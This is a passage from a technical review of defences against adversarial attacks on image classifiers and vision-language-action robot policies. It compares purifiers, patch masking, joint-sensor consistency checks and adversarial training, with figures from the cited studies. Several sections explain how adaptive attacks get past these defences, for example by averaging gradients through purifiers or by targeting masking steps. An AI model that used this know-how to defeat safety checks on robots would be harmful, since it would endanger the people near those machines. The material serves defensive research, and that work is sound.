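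In the first five rows, training had already made the classifier robust, and none of the defences improved on it. Four made it slightly worse. Some of these drops are only one or two points, and several tests used only 1,000 images, so it is safer to conclude that these defences added nothing than that they did harm. The defences in the other four rows improved on a weak classifier. The largest gain was from 0% to 33.7%, but it multiplied the run time by 176, and training alone had brought one of the classifiers in the table to 66.6%.

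Many of the original tests used attacks optimised against the classifier alone. Some of these were weaker still because AutoAttack, a widely used battery of attacks, returns the original image whenever it fails to fool the classifier. If the classifier is already robust, most of the "attacked" images passed to the full defence are therefore clean. For the defence in the first row, transferring AutoAttack's images gave a robust accuracy of 60.9%. When Croce and colleagues kept the most harmful perturbation for every image, even if it had not fooled the classifier, robust accuracy fell to 52.2%.

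The defence in the second row makes a classifier more confident in its first answer without changing that answer, so an image that fools the classifier also fools the defended version. The defence seemed to work because very high confidence left the attack without a useful gradient. An attack that used only the predicted labels brought the defended and undefended classifiers to the same 66.6%.

The detector-based purifier in the third row also had one apparent success. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, it raised robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1% under a direct attack, or to 25.0% when the attacker had more time. However, Croce and colleagues could get more than 40% on the same data with standard adversarial training. They still regard test-time defences as promising, and suggest that the extra computation would be worthwhile if it forced the attacker to use even more.

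### Purification under adaptive attack

That study covered mostly early defences and did not include DiffPure. A diffusion purifier is random, so an adaptive attacker averages the gradient over many runs. The gradient also has to pass through every denoising step, which takes so much memory that Guesmi and Shafique could not compute it in full for DiffPure. To avoid this, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the purifier returned the image unchanged, or approximate the purifier with fewer, longer steps.

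DiffPure's measured robustness depends heavily on the attack. In results that Nguyen and colleagues compiled for one CIFAR-10 classifier, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 81% against the first shortcut, 63% against AutoAttack and 47% against averaged gradient descent that took the denoising steps into account. An attacker can choose whichever attack works best, so 47% is the figure to use. On ImageNet, Guesmi and Shafique found that DiffPure scored 67% when AutoAttack targeted only the classifier and 41% when it took the purifier's randomness into account. They couldn't compute the full gradient, so a stronger attack might lower the 41% further.

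NADD's shorter process makes the full gradient practical to compute, so its results are easier to trust. With the same CIFAR-10 classifier, it scored 71% under AutoAttack and 59.5% under averaged gradient descent. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same size in that comparison scored 63.4% and 66.0% respectively. The trained classifier is about four points ahead when each defence is judged by its lower score, and it needs no purifier. Nguyen and colleagues instead emphasise NADD's lead under AutoAttack.

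They also claim a record for ImageNet, where NADD scored 44.2% against 39.1% for the best adversarially trained model in their table. I am cautious about this claim for two reasons.

 

The ImageNet figure comes from AutoAttack alone, and on CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack was more than 11 points higher than under the other test. The comparison also leaves out stronger adversarially trained models. Huang and colleagues list one, the much larger ConvNeXt-L, at 57.7% under AutoAttack for image changes of the same size.

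It is less clear whether distilled purifiers keep their robustness, and the evidence for DBLP's robustness is weaker than the evidence for its speed. DBLP reported 74.8% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, only about three points below its accuracy on clean images. DiffPure showed a similarly small gap in Guesmi and Shafique's fixed test (67.0% against 67.8%), but lost 26 points when the attack took the purifier into account. DBLP's result would therefore be ordinary if the attack was fixed, but remarkable if it was adaptive. DBLP did worse against Diff-PGD, an attack that itself uses a diffusion model, with changes of up to 8/255. Its robust accuracy was 63.0% with ResNet-50, the classifier that Huang and colleagues had attacked to train DBLP, and 38.2% with a vision transformer, the type of network that OpenVLA uses as its visual encoder.

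DRIFT, Guesmi and Shafique's own defence, uses small filters instead of diffusion. It places the filters, each with two convolutional layers, in front of a frozen classifier and chooses among them at random. Training makes the gradients through different filters point in different directions, so that an attack on one filter is less likely to work on another. The filters add only 0.4 ms. On one ImageNet classifier, DRIFT scored 84.7% without an attack and 50.1% under the strongest attack reported. Separating the gradients matters a great deal, since filters trained without it, on clean and attacked images, scored 75.7% under a fixed attack and 3.7% under an adaptive one.

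These results need independent confirmation, especially since DRIFT works by making the attacker's gradients less useful. The comparison with adversarial training also looks too favourable to DRIFT. Guesmi and Shafique's adversarially trained ImageNet model scored 3.1% under AutoAttack, while the four adversarially trained models in Nguyen and colleagues' table scored between 28% and 39% against image changes of the same size.

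### Masking patches

All these results concern small changes to every pixel. A printed patch is a different problem, because moderate noise won't hide a bold pattern, and a purifier that stays close to the original image may reproduce the patch as part of the scene. Patch defences therefore usually try to cover the patch or limit its influence. Some are certified, which means a proof guarantees the right answer for certain images against every patch up to a given size.

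PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) masks part of the image, one position at a time, with positions chosen so that at least one mask hides the whole adversarial patch, wherever it is. The classifier labels the image once for each mask. If all the labels agree, the defence returns that label. If they disagree, the defence takes each mask that gave a minority label and adds a second mask in every position. If the label stays the same under all the second masks, the defence returns it. If no minority label passes this test, the defence returns the majority label.

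This defence works if the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. On the attacked image, the mask that hides the patch then gives the right label, whatever second mask the defence adds. The defence rejects a wrong minority label because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right label. If the right label is in the minority, it stays the same under every second mask, so the defence outputs it.

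The amount of computation depends on the number of masks. For an image 224 pixels wide and a patch 32 pixels wide, a 6-by-6 grid of positions needs masks 64 pixels wide. If the labels agree, the defence takes 36 forward passes. In the worst case it also tries all 630 pairs of masks, for a total of 666 passes. A 3-by-3 grid needs only 9 passes, or 45 in the worst case, but its masks are 96 pixels wide and each hides 18% of the image. These larger masks make the classifier more likely to make mistakes, and the guarantee covers fewer images. A GPU can process several masked images at once, but an attacker who causes disagreement can still trigger the slow second round.

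Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed a certified defence in which the classifier labels one narrow vertical band of the image at a time, and the label with the most votes wins. With one band for every column, a 224-pixel-wide image takes 224 passes. If the bands are 25 pixels wide, a 32-pixel patch can touch at most $32+25-1=56$ of them. Switching all 56 votes from the winner to one other label would reduce the winner's lead by 112, so the patch cannot change the result if the lead is more than 112 votes.

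Neither guarantee holds for a patch larger than the designer allowed for, and a patch can fill more of the image as a camera approaches it. Both methods also compare discrete labels, so they need changes before they can protect a model that outputs continuous movements.

Randomised smoothing, which combines a classifier's predictions on many noisy copies of an image, gives a different guarantee, covering attacks up to a given $\ell_2$ size (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Guesmi and Shafique cite certified accuracies for ResNet-50 on ImageNet that fall from 56% at a size of 0.5 to 20% at 3.0. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by half the brightness range gives a size of about 28, far larger than the sizes these guarantees cover.

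### What test-time defences offer that training does not

A test-time defence can protect a classifier whose weights the developer cannot change, and the same purifier can serve several classifiers. Diffusion purifiers can also use an existing diffusion model. These advantages are smaller for the faster defences. DBLP needed 20,000 training iterations with attacks on a particular classifier, and DRIFT trains its filters using gradients from the classifier it protects, although that classifier's weights stay fixed.

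Vision-language classifiers such as CLIP compare the features of an image with those of short texts, like "a photo of a dog", and choose the closest match. A defence can therefore adjust the text prompt for each image. One approach makes many cropped copies of the image and tunes the prompt until the predictions for the copies agree. With 64 copies, this takes 64 forward passes through the image encoder, plus forward and backward passes through the text encoder. If the attack has already pushed most copies towards the wrong label, tuning for agreement may just make the classifier more confident in that label.

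The strongest argument for purification is that it sometimes works against unforeseen attacks. Huang and colleagues compared defences on CIFAR-10 under three limits on the attacker. The $\ell_\infty$ limit applies to the largest change to any pixel, the $\ell_1$ limit to the sum of all changes, and the $\ell_2$ limit to their size as defined above. The adversarially trained models and DBLP were trained using only $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

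| Defence | $\ell_\infty$ attack | $\ell_1$ attack | $\ell_2$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, four models | 64–71% | 8–12% | 28–32% |
| DiffPure | 42% | 44% | 61% |
| DBLP | 58% | 64% | 59% |

Adversarial training did best against the attack used in training and lost most of its robustness against the other two. DiffPure was more than 20 points worse against the first attack but about 30 points better against the others. The $\ell_1$ result may matter most for patches, because an $\ell_1$ limit lets an attacker make large changes to a few pixels. But an $\ell_1$ attack can also scatter its changes across the image, so a good score against it doesn't guarantee protection against a solid printed pattern.

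## Can a robot afford a defence that runs while it moves?

A diffusion purifier can take seconds to clean one photograph, but other run-time defences need far less computation. Guo and colleagues made the most direct comparison of training-only and run-time defences for robot policies. They tested their training-only defence, RobustVLA, against BYOVLA, which edits the camera image while the robot works. RobustVLA was more robust and ran 50.6 times as fast. However, BYOVLA needs an unusually large amount of computation for a run-time defence. A newer one, which compares the camera image with readings from the robot's joint sensors, appears to need very little until it detects an attack.

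### How BYOVLA edits the image

Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, designed BYOVLA ("Bring Your Own VLA") for policies that fail when there is clutter on the table or the background has a new colour. It leaves the policy's weights alone and works in three steps:

1. GPT-4o, a general vision-language model, examines the first image and lists everything irrelevant to the task. A segmentation model then outlines those regions.
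2. BYOVLA blurs an irrelevant object, or adds noise to an irrelevant part of the background, and runs the policy again. If the predicted movement changes by more than 2 mm for an object or 1 mm for background, it counts the policy as sensitive to that region.
3. An image editor paints over the objects to which the policy is sensitive, and BYOVLA recolours the background in the same way.

The second step matters because editing too much of the image can also lower the success rate. Octo, a small policy with 93 million parameters, put a carrot on a plate in 67% of attempts, and adding five irrelevant objects cut that rate by 40 percentage points. BYOVLA restored the original rate, but painting over every irrelevant object did not. Hancock and colleagues suggest that Octo was trained on cluttered scenes, so an emptied scene was unlike its training data. With OpenVLA in a more cluttered kitchen,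 BYOVLA recovered about half of a 40-point loss, partly because GPT-4o failed to detect some pan lids.

These tests used ordinary kitchen objects in scenes where nothing else moved. Hancock and colleagues did not test a printed patch, though it might seem an obvious thing to paint over.

### How RobustVLA trains a policy

RobustVLA fine-tunes the policy to cope with disturbances to both its inputs and its outputs. Its main version builds on π0, which generates actions by flow matching. The model starts from random numbers and shifts them step by step towards an action chunk, following a velocity that the network predicts. In training, the loss $L(o,A)$ is the average squared difference between the predicted velocity and the one that leads to the demonstrator's action $A$, given the observation $o$. With the settings that Guo and colleagues used, RobustVLA minimises

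$$L(o,A)\;+\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 0.03} L(o,\,A+\delta)\;+\;\max_{\lVert\eta\rVert_\infty\le 8/255} L(\omega(o)+\eta,\,A).$$

The first term is π0's ordinary training loss. The second makes the outputs more robust. A three-step gradient search finds the small change $\delta$ to the demonstrated action that the network fits worst, and the network then trains on that altered action as well. Guo and colleagues compare this to label smoothing, which discourages overconfidence in a single answer. This training doesn't teach the robot to recover from a mistake, because the data are fixed recordings that seldom contain recoveries.

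The third term makes the policy give consistent actions when its inputs change. The disturbance $\omega$, such as rotating the image or rewording the instruction, doesn't change the task, so the target action stays the same. The search also adds a small worst-case change $\eta$ to the pixels.

RobustVLA has to choose one disturbance $\omega$ for each training step. It treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best slot machine by trying them. At step $n$ it picks the disturbance $i$ with the highest value of

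$$r_i+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{N_i}},$$

where $r_i$ is how much the disturbance raises the loss, on a normalised scale, and $N_i$ is how often RobustVLA has already picked it. The first part favours the most harmful disturbances, and the second favours those it has rarely tried. With $\alpha=1$, a disturbance that it has picked 4 times in 100 steps gets a bonus of 1.07, while one that it has picked 50 times gets 0.30. The rarer one therefore wins unless its $r_i$ is at least 0.77 lower.

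### What the comparison measured

Guo and colleagues tested 17 disturbances on LIBERO. Five altered the robot's actions, for example with random noise or a constant offset. Six altered the camera image, three the surroundings and three the instruction. The next table averages their π0 results by type.

| Disturbance | π0 alone | π0 with BYOVLA | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 95.2% | 95.5% |
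| Actions (5 types) | 44.5% | 43.6% | 53.3% |
| Camera image (6 types) | 62.6% | 66.6% | 90.0% |
| Surroundings (3 types) | 74.8% | 75.3% | 76.9% |
| Instruction (3 types) | 80.9% | 81.8% | 88.5% |
| All 17 | 62.6% | 64.0% | 76.6% |

RobustVLA's recovery share was 42% over all 17 disturbances. It was 82% for disturbances to the camera image, 50% for instructions, 17% for actions and 10% for the surroundings. Its clean performance hardly changed. BYOVLA edits only images, so the differences of about a point in its action and instruction rows are probably due to chance.

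The bandit seems to matter, since the average fell to 69.3% without it. A policy trained on randomly chosen input disturbances scored 61.8%, slightly below π0. On OpenVLA, which was much more fragile, the average rose from 34.4% to 47.6%, compared with 37.2% for BYOVLA.

The researchers also fine-tuned π0 for four tasks on a real FR5 arm, with 25 demonstrations per task. Without disturbances, every method succeeded in every attempt. In 160 disturbed trials per method, with changes such as a neon light, poor motor calibration and instructions in dialect, RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than π0's. Part of this advantage comes from the small amount of training data. In one task, π0 improved from 37.5% with 25 demonstrations to 65% with 100, while RobustVLA improved from 92.5% to 95%.

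Almost all the test disturbances are noise or natural variation, and none is an optimised attack on the camera image. Even the "adversarial prompts" are just typing errors, odd capitals and irrelevant phrases. RobustVLA was also trained on many of the same kinds of input disturbance used in the test. Success against random dead pixels is weak evidence that it would withstand an optimised patch.

### Where the 50-fold speed advantage comes from

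RobustVLA spent about 11 seconds on inference per attempt, much the same as π0. The 50.6-fold ratio implies that BYOVLA took about nine minutes.

Nine minutes is far longer than Hancock and colleagues' own timings suggest for their normal set-up. On an RTX 4090 with Octo, the GPT-4o request took under three seconds and the rest of the procedure about two. Nine minutes is enough time to repeat that two-second part roughly 270 times. Guo and colleagues do describe repeated calls to external models, but Hancock and colleagues called GPT-4o and tested the policy's sensitivity only once, at the start of each attempt. In their static scenes, repeating the sensitivity test at every step brought no benefit.

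A lighter configuration would therefore probably have narrowed the gap. BYOVLA would still be slow if it had to segment and repaint every new image. But a robot that handles stationary objects could easily wait five seconds before it starts to move.

### Comparing the camera with the joints

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) uses proprioception, a robot's measurement of its own position through sensors in its joints. A patch cannot alter this measurement. Wang and colleagues noticed that patches which work across many tasks tend to distort how the policy's visual encoder represents the robot. Some create robot-like features where the patch is, as if a second arm had appeared, and others suppress the features of the real arm.

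Their defence checks for this in three steps:

1. It calculates from the joint angles and the camera's known position where the wrist, palm and gripper should appear in the image. This marks certain tiles of the picture as robot.
2. It compares each tile's features with typical robot features and typical background features, which it has learned from 1,000 clean images per LIBERO suite. The result is a weight $w_k$ for each tile $k$, which is high if the tile resembles the robot. The weights add up to 1.
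3. It measures how far the robot-like tiles lie from where the robot should be:

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_k w_k\,d_k^2}$$

Here $d_k$ is the distance from tile $k$ to the nearest tile marked as robot. If all the weight lies on the robot, $D$ is zero. If a patch eight tiles away receives 30% of the weight and the robot receives the rest, $D$ is $\sqrt{0.3\times 64}$, or about 4.4 tiles. The detector raises an alarm when $D$ exceeds a threshold. The researchers set this threshold using clean images with patches of random noise, so the detector needs no examples of real attacks.

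After an alarm, the defence looks for the patch by computing the gradient of $D$ with respect to the pixels, which shows where a small change would affect the mismatch most. Gradients are noisy, so it averages them over 16 copies of the image with random noise added. It leaves out the tiles where the robot should be and ranks the rest. Then it masks the highest-ranked tile so that the encoder ignores it, runs the encoder again and recalculates $D$. It keeps masking tiles until $D$ falls below the threshold or it reaches a fixed limit, and the policy then acts on the unmasked tiles.

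### The cost before and after an alarm

Wang and colleagues call their defence lightweight but report no measured latency for either the constant check or the response to an alarm. *TrustVLA* (2026) measures these two latencies separately for a run-time defence against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model during training.

By a rough estimate, the constant check needs little computation. It can reuse the image features that the policy already computes. If each tile has about 1,000 feature values, comparing it with the two sets of typical features takes about 2 million multiplications. OpenVLA's visual encoder, with some 600 million parameters, needs roughly 600 million multiplications per tile, so the comparison adds well under 1% to the encoder's work. Projecting the robot's outline into the image takes some further geometry. Even running the encoder a second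 time just for the check would add about 4 ms for π0 on an RTX 4090, based on the timings of Ma and colleagues.

Responding to an alarm takes much longer. π0's encoder takes about 2 ms per image, and a backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward one, so the 16 noisy copies would need about 96 ms. Masking 20 tiles one by one would add another 40 ms, bringing the total to roughly 140 ms. Better code could shorten this. For instance, the ranking is complete before the masking starts, so a GPU could test masks covering different numbers of tiles in parallel.

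By this estimate, the response would fit in the 390 ms that the π0.5 arm had to spare, but not in the 60 ms available to the gripper that caught a falling pen. A patch that stays in view would also trigger the response on nearly every image.

### How well the joint check works

In simulation, the defence flagged 97.8% of attacked images for OpenVLA and 93.8% for π0 at the chosen threshold, with false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of clean images. At ten images a second, a rate of 1.7% means a false alarm about every six seconds, and each one triggers the slow response. Even so, OpenVLA's clean success rate over the four LIBERO suites averaged 68% both with and without the defence.

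The next table shows how often the robot completed its task in 100 attempts per suite. UADA is a patch that pushes the predicted actions as far as possible from the correct ones, and VLA-Hijack suppresses the robot's own features. The "phantom robot" is a second robot arm added to the image.

| Policy and attack | No attack | Attacked | Attacked, with defence | Retention | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
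| OpenVLA, UADA | 68% | 0% | 64% | 94% | 94% |
| OpenVLA, VLA-Hijack | 68% | 2% | 62% | 92% | 91% |
| OpenVLA, phantom robot | 68% | 4% | 60% | 89% | 88% |
| π0, VLA-Hijack | 92% | 21% | 89% | 97% | 96% |
| π0, phantom robot | 92% | 45% | 83% | 90% | 81% |

Two other attacks did less damage to π0. The EDPA patch of Xu and colleagues, for instance, lowered its success rate only to 82%, so the defence had little to recover.

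All the patches in the table were fixed attacks. Wang and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks, both variants of UADA against OpenVLA on the Spatial suite. One penalised the patch for changing the robot's features, and the other for raising $D$. A weak penalty left the patch harmful but detectable. A strong penalty made it harder to detect, but the patch then did little more damage than one of random noise.

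That is encouraging, but the test covered only two variants of one attack on one suite, and neither variant targeted the masking step. An attacker might look for a patch that makes the defence mask the object the robot is supposed to pick up. Croce and colleagues found that several run-time defences of classifiers failed when someone other than their designers attacked them.

Wang and colleagues also tested the defence with OpenVLA on a real WidowX arm, which had to put a yellow duck in a blue bowl. Without the defence, the arm succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts when there was no patch and in 5 of 20 when there was one. The defence detected the patch in all 20 attempts, and the arm completed the task in 16 of them. Retention was 84% and the recovery share was 79%. With only 20 attempts, the defended robot's true success rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

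### What the joint check assumes

The defence relies on the joint sensors. An attacker who can only place objects in front of the camera cannot change the sensor readings, but one who has broken into the robot's computer could. The readings must also correspond to the moment the image was taken. If the camera is 100 ms behind and the arm moves at 20 cm a second, the image shows the arm 2 cm from where the sensors place it, unless the software corrects for the delay.

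The camera has to stay where it was during calibration. When Wang and colleagues rotated the viewpoint by 5 degrees, the mismatch score distinguished shifted images from normal ones almost as well as it distinguished attacked images. They present this as a benefit, because the robot can detect that its camera has moved. But a moved camera triggers the same alarm as an attack, so the defence would mask parts of a good image. Changes in lighting and background caused much less trouble.

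A more basic assumption is that the attack distorts the image of the robot itself. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attack on one task could change how an object appears to the policy and leave the robot's features intact. They argue that such an attack requires detailed knowledge of the task and would not transfer well to others. However, anyone who has watched the robot at work may have that knowledge.

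The defence may also miss a patch on the robot itself. The detector treats robot-like features on the gripper as normal, and the search for the patch leaves out those tiles. Wang and colleagues tested patches one or more tiles away, but not a sticker on the gripper.

### Other run-time defences for robots

*Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) also uses features that the policy has already computed. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of these features, estimates whether a patch is present. If so, the defence subtracts part of one internal feature that tends to appear with patches. Both operations need very little computation compared with running the policy, but they improved robustness only slightly. When a patch appeared ten times during an attempt, the defence raised π0.5's success rate from 26.0% to 32.4%, compared with 54.4% without an attack.

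Better detection would not have helped much, because a version given the exact times the patch was present did no better (29.2%). The weakness seems to lie in how the defence responds. Subtracting the feature all the time cut clean success from 54.4% to 35.2%, so the feature evidently carries information the policy needs.

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's attention, which indicates the parts of the image that most influence its computation. The defence looks for areas outside the robot's arm that attract persistent attention. It tries several local edits and keeps one that draws attention away from the area, provided that a different kind of edit has a similar effect on the rest of the image. It stores successful edits and retests them as the scene changes. Against the UADA attack, it raised OpenVLA's success rate from 0% to 52.9%, compared with 40.8% for PAD, an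 older method that locates and removes patches.

RECLAIM's mean decision time was 549 ms per control step, 77% less than PAD's, which implies about 2.4 seconds for PAD. OpenVLA produces one action at a time, so a robot with RECLAIM would make fewer than two moves a second. That may be acceptable for stationary objects, but it is too slow for following a moving one.

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adapts the double masking of PatchCleanser to continuous movements. Its defence hides one part of the image, predicts an action chunk, and certifies the chunk if the prediction stays nearly the same whichever second part it also hides. Wherever a patch within the size limit appears, one of the second masks hides it, so the certified chunk is close to one that the patch could not have influenced. This guarantees task success only if actions that close to the patch-free ones are always good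 enough.

CertVLA has to run the policy many times. With an 8-by-8 grid of masks, one of the settings Lu and colleagues examine, the first masked image can pass after 66 runs. If every masked image failed only at its last check, the total would be 4,161. At 27 ms per run, the fastest time for π0, 66 runs would take 1.8 seconds one after another, although a GPU could process some of them together. In ten trials on a real robot, a patch reduced π0.5's success rate from 90% to 40%. CertVLA raised it to 60%, and half of those successes had a certificate for every action chunk.

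### When the speed objection still applies

The claim that run-time defences are too slow for robots fits BYOVLA and CertVLA much better than it fits the joint check. Detection need not add noticeable delay if it reuses features that the policy already computes. Responding to an alarm usually takes the most computation, but a robot that can safely pause can stop and call a person, which takes almost none. The robot then fails to finish the task, but it avoids acting on a corrupted image.

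A robot that cannot pause has to keep moving while it cleans the image. A training-only defence is more attractive for such a robot because it adds no delay when an attack begins. But the published results don't show which approach preserves more task success, because Guo and colleagues tested mostly noise and natural variation, while Wang and colleagues tested patches.

A developer could also combine the two by hardening the policy in training and adding the joint check as an alarm. If the training changed the visual encoder, the developer would have to measure the typical robot and background features again, which takes about 1,000 clean images for each set of tasks. The check might become less sensitive, because it relies on the patch distorting the robot's features, and the patch should distort them less when the encoder is hardened.

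## Does adversarial training make learned controllers safer or less reliable?

Adversarial training changes the policy itself, so it can affect a robot's behaviour even when nobody is attacking it, whereas a detector leaves that behaviour unchanged until it raises an alarm. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) argued in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* that this effect is harmful. In their experiments, adversarially trained controllers made new mistakes in ordinary use, and the robot performed best without adversarial training.

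### Three kinds of error

Lechner and colleagues classify a controller's errors by where they occur among its possible inputs. They count an output as an error if its loss exceeds a threshold $\eta$.

- A transient error is an isolated bad input whose close neighbours all have losses below $\eta$. For example, a robot might read one video frame of a person standing still as a start signal, although it reads the nearly identical frames before and after correctly.
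- A systematic error is a loss above $\eta$ on every input, as when a robot always steers a few degrees too far left.
- A conditional error is an average loss above $\eta$ in one region of inputs and below $\eta$ elsewhere. A robot with this fault might drive well in open space but refuse to go forward in a narrow hallway.

An accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these errors, even though a single misread frame can make a parked robot move, while a fault that occurs only in hallways does no harm until the robot reaches one.

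### Why hardening might cause them

The argument uses a generalisation of adversarial training called safety-domain training. A safety domain $D_i$ is a set of inputs that should all lead to the same kind of output $z_i$. For a robot with a laser scanner, it could contain every scan that shows an obstacle within 20 cm, and $z_i$ would be any movement except forward. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_{\tilde{x}\in D_i}L\big(z_i,f(\tilde{x})\big).$$

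The first term is the ordinary loss of the network $f$ on $n$ training examples. The second is the worst loss in each of the $k$ domains, averaged and weighted by $\lambda$. Adversarial training is the special case in which each domain is a small neighbourhood around one training example.

Training stops only when the worst loss in every domain is at most $\delta$, so the average loss inside the domains is also at most $\delta$. The loss outside them has no such limit. Lechner and colleagues assume that the network's ordinary training loss cannot fall below $\delta$ and that the network does no better on new data than on training data. Under these assumptions, the average loss outside the domains is at least $\delta$, and so at least as high as the average loss inside.

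The argument rests on two further assumptions about where errors occur: training on one input affects only similar inputs, and retraining by itself introduces no errors. Under these assumptions, any new error must lie just outside a safety domain. With adversarial training, the domains are tiny and scattered over all the data, so new errors can appear almost anywhere.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It compares two regions of inputs for one network, not a hardened network with an ordinary one, and its assumption about the training loss already contains half of the conclusion. The theory is therefore more useful for predicting where errors will occur than for showing that hardening causes more of them, and the case against adversarial training depends mainly on the experiments.

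### The robot that follows a person

Lechner and colleagues built a four-wheeled robot that follows its operator at a distance of about a metre. One network detects hand gestures in the camera images and switches the robot's follow mode on or off. Another turns a laser scan of 541 distances into one of seven movements.

The team hardened the gesture network against changes of 1 or 2 brightness steps out of 255 per pixel. For the laser network they used certified training, which computes an upper bound on the worst loss in each domain. This guarantees that the robot won't drive forward into an obstacle. Level 1 covers obstacles that at least three neighbouring laser beams detect, and level 2 covers those that a single beam detects. Level 3 also allows the other beams to measure longer distances. They then tested each network in seven scenarios without attacks.

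| Network | Hardening | Validation accuracy, no attack | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures | None | 98.4% | 2 misread gestures |
| Gestures | 1/255 | 92.8% | 2 misread gestures |
| Gestures | 2/255 | 71.9% | 18 misread gestures |
| Laser | None | 84.7% | 7 of 7 scenarios completed |
| Laser | Level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Laser | Level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Laser | Level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

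The errors mostly occurred where the theory predicts. The 18 misread gestures were spread over all seven scenarios, as transient errors would be. At levels 1 and 2, the laser network failed only while driving forward, close to the edge of its safety domains. It failed around boxes and in a narrow hallway at both levels, and also at a gate at level 2.

The ordinary laser network completed all seven scenarios, but an attack could make it drive forward with a large object 10 cm in front of it. The hardened versions are immune to that attack. With so few scenarios, the difference between seven successes and five could easily be luck, but the difference between seven and none could not.

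The result for the most strongly hardened gesture network is weak evidence of how much robustness reduces performance, because that network never became robust. It classified only 32.5% of attacked training images correctly, no better than guessing among three gestures. The researchers had retrained only its last few layers, so the earlier layers probably still passed on distorted features.

### What larger models changed

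A year later, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) tested 456 models to find out whether newer techniques had reduced the accuracy lost through adversarial training. The team tried larger networks, vision transformers, smoother activation functions and stronger weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small. They also tried adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the weights as well as the inputs during training.

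For gesture recognition, they retrained every layer this time. The table shows accuracy under attacks of up to 8/255 and accuracy on newly collected images without an attack.

| Model | Attack size in training | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (24 million weights) | None | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| ResNet50 | 4/255 | 77.0% | 68.6% |
| ViT-Small (22 million) | None | 0.8% | 94.1% |
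| ViT-Large (304 million) | None | 20.8% | 85.9% |
| ViT-Large with weight perturbation | 8/255 | 89.7% | 88.9% |

Lechner and colleagues conclude that the harm to clean accuracy still outweighs the improvements from these techniques by an order of magnitude. The last row of the table fits that conclusion poorly, because its clean accuracy is about five points below the best ordinary model's, while its accuracy under attack is about 90% instead of 1%. However, the test used the same type of attack as training, so a stronger one might do more damage. ViT-Large also has 14 times as many weights as ViT-Small, which may make it too slow for a robot that must react quickly.

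Their driving experiment supports the pessimistic conclusion better. Networks learned from a human driver to predict the curvature of the road from camera images, then steered a simulated car. In summer and winter conditions, which matched the training data, most of the normally trained networks completed all 200 runs, but none of the networks trained against the larger attacks could drive safely. In autumn and at night, which the training data did not include, adversarial training made every type of network worse. The runs contained no attacks, so they measured only the harm from adversarial training and not any protection it gave. The driving networks had at most 7.7 million weights, and it is unclear whether a model the size of ViT-Large would have avoided the problem.

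Certified training of the laser network had improved least. Making the network 16 times larger raised its accuracy at level 2 from 76.3% to 78.5%. No certified network reached 80%, the minimum that seemed necessary in the earlier robot tests. Today's VLA models are even larger, and hardening them need not reduce clean success much, since RobustVLA lost only half a point.

### Learning from reward against an adversary

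The controllers so far learned by copying examples. In reinforcement learning, a policy instead tries actions, receives a reward after each one, and adjusts its weights to collect more reward over a whole episode. An attacker can plan over the whole episode too. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, train such an adversary for a simulated car that has to turn left across oncoming traffic. The car's policy receives its own speed and heading and the distance, direction and speed of six nearby vehicles, and it outputs an acceleration. At each step of an attack:

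1. The adversary sees the true observation $o$ and picks the acceleration it wants the car to choose.
2. A gradient search finds a change $\delta$, with no input value altered by more than $\epsilon$, that brings the policy's output as close as possible to that acceleration.
3. The car acts on $o+\delta$. The adversary receives a reward of 1 if there is a collision and 0 otherwise.

The real traffic stays the same, and only the car's information about it is wrong. In one simulated episode, the ordinary policies crashed at around steps 15 to 20, after several attacked steps that had no immediate effect.

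One way to train against such an adversary is state-adversarial regularisation, which penalises a policy for reacting to small changes in its observations. Fan and colleagues do this by limiting the average of $\lVert\pi(o)-\pi(o+\delta)\rVert^2$, the squared difference between the actions that the policy $\pi$ chooses with and without the attack $\delta$. The weight of the penalty rises while the difference exceeds the limit and falls otherwise. In one example, an attack made a car trained without the limit accelerate when it should have braked. A car trained with the limit still braked under attack, but at 6 m/s² instead of 5.

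Low sensitivity to small changes in a single observation isn't enough to make a controller robust. A policy trained with TD3, an ordinary reinforcement-learning method, had relatively low sensitivity but completed only 3.4% of its turns when the adversary could plan ahead.

Worst-case-aware training estimates how badly an episode could end after each action. Fan and colleagues take this estimate from the adversary, which learns to predict how likely each action is to lead to a collision. They require the predicted risk to stay low for the actions the car chooses from unaltered observations, so that adversarial training doesn't make it drive recklessly in normal traffic.

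Another option is to alternate between training the policy and training the adversary, so that the policy doesn't get used to one fixed attack. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) does this with an adversary that can attack at most five times in an episode of up to 30 steps and must learn when an attack does most harm. Because attacked moments are rare in the training data, the method, CARRL, stores them separately and draws half of each training batch from them. It also penalises changes in the policy's actions, but only for attacked moments.

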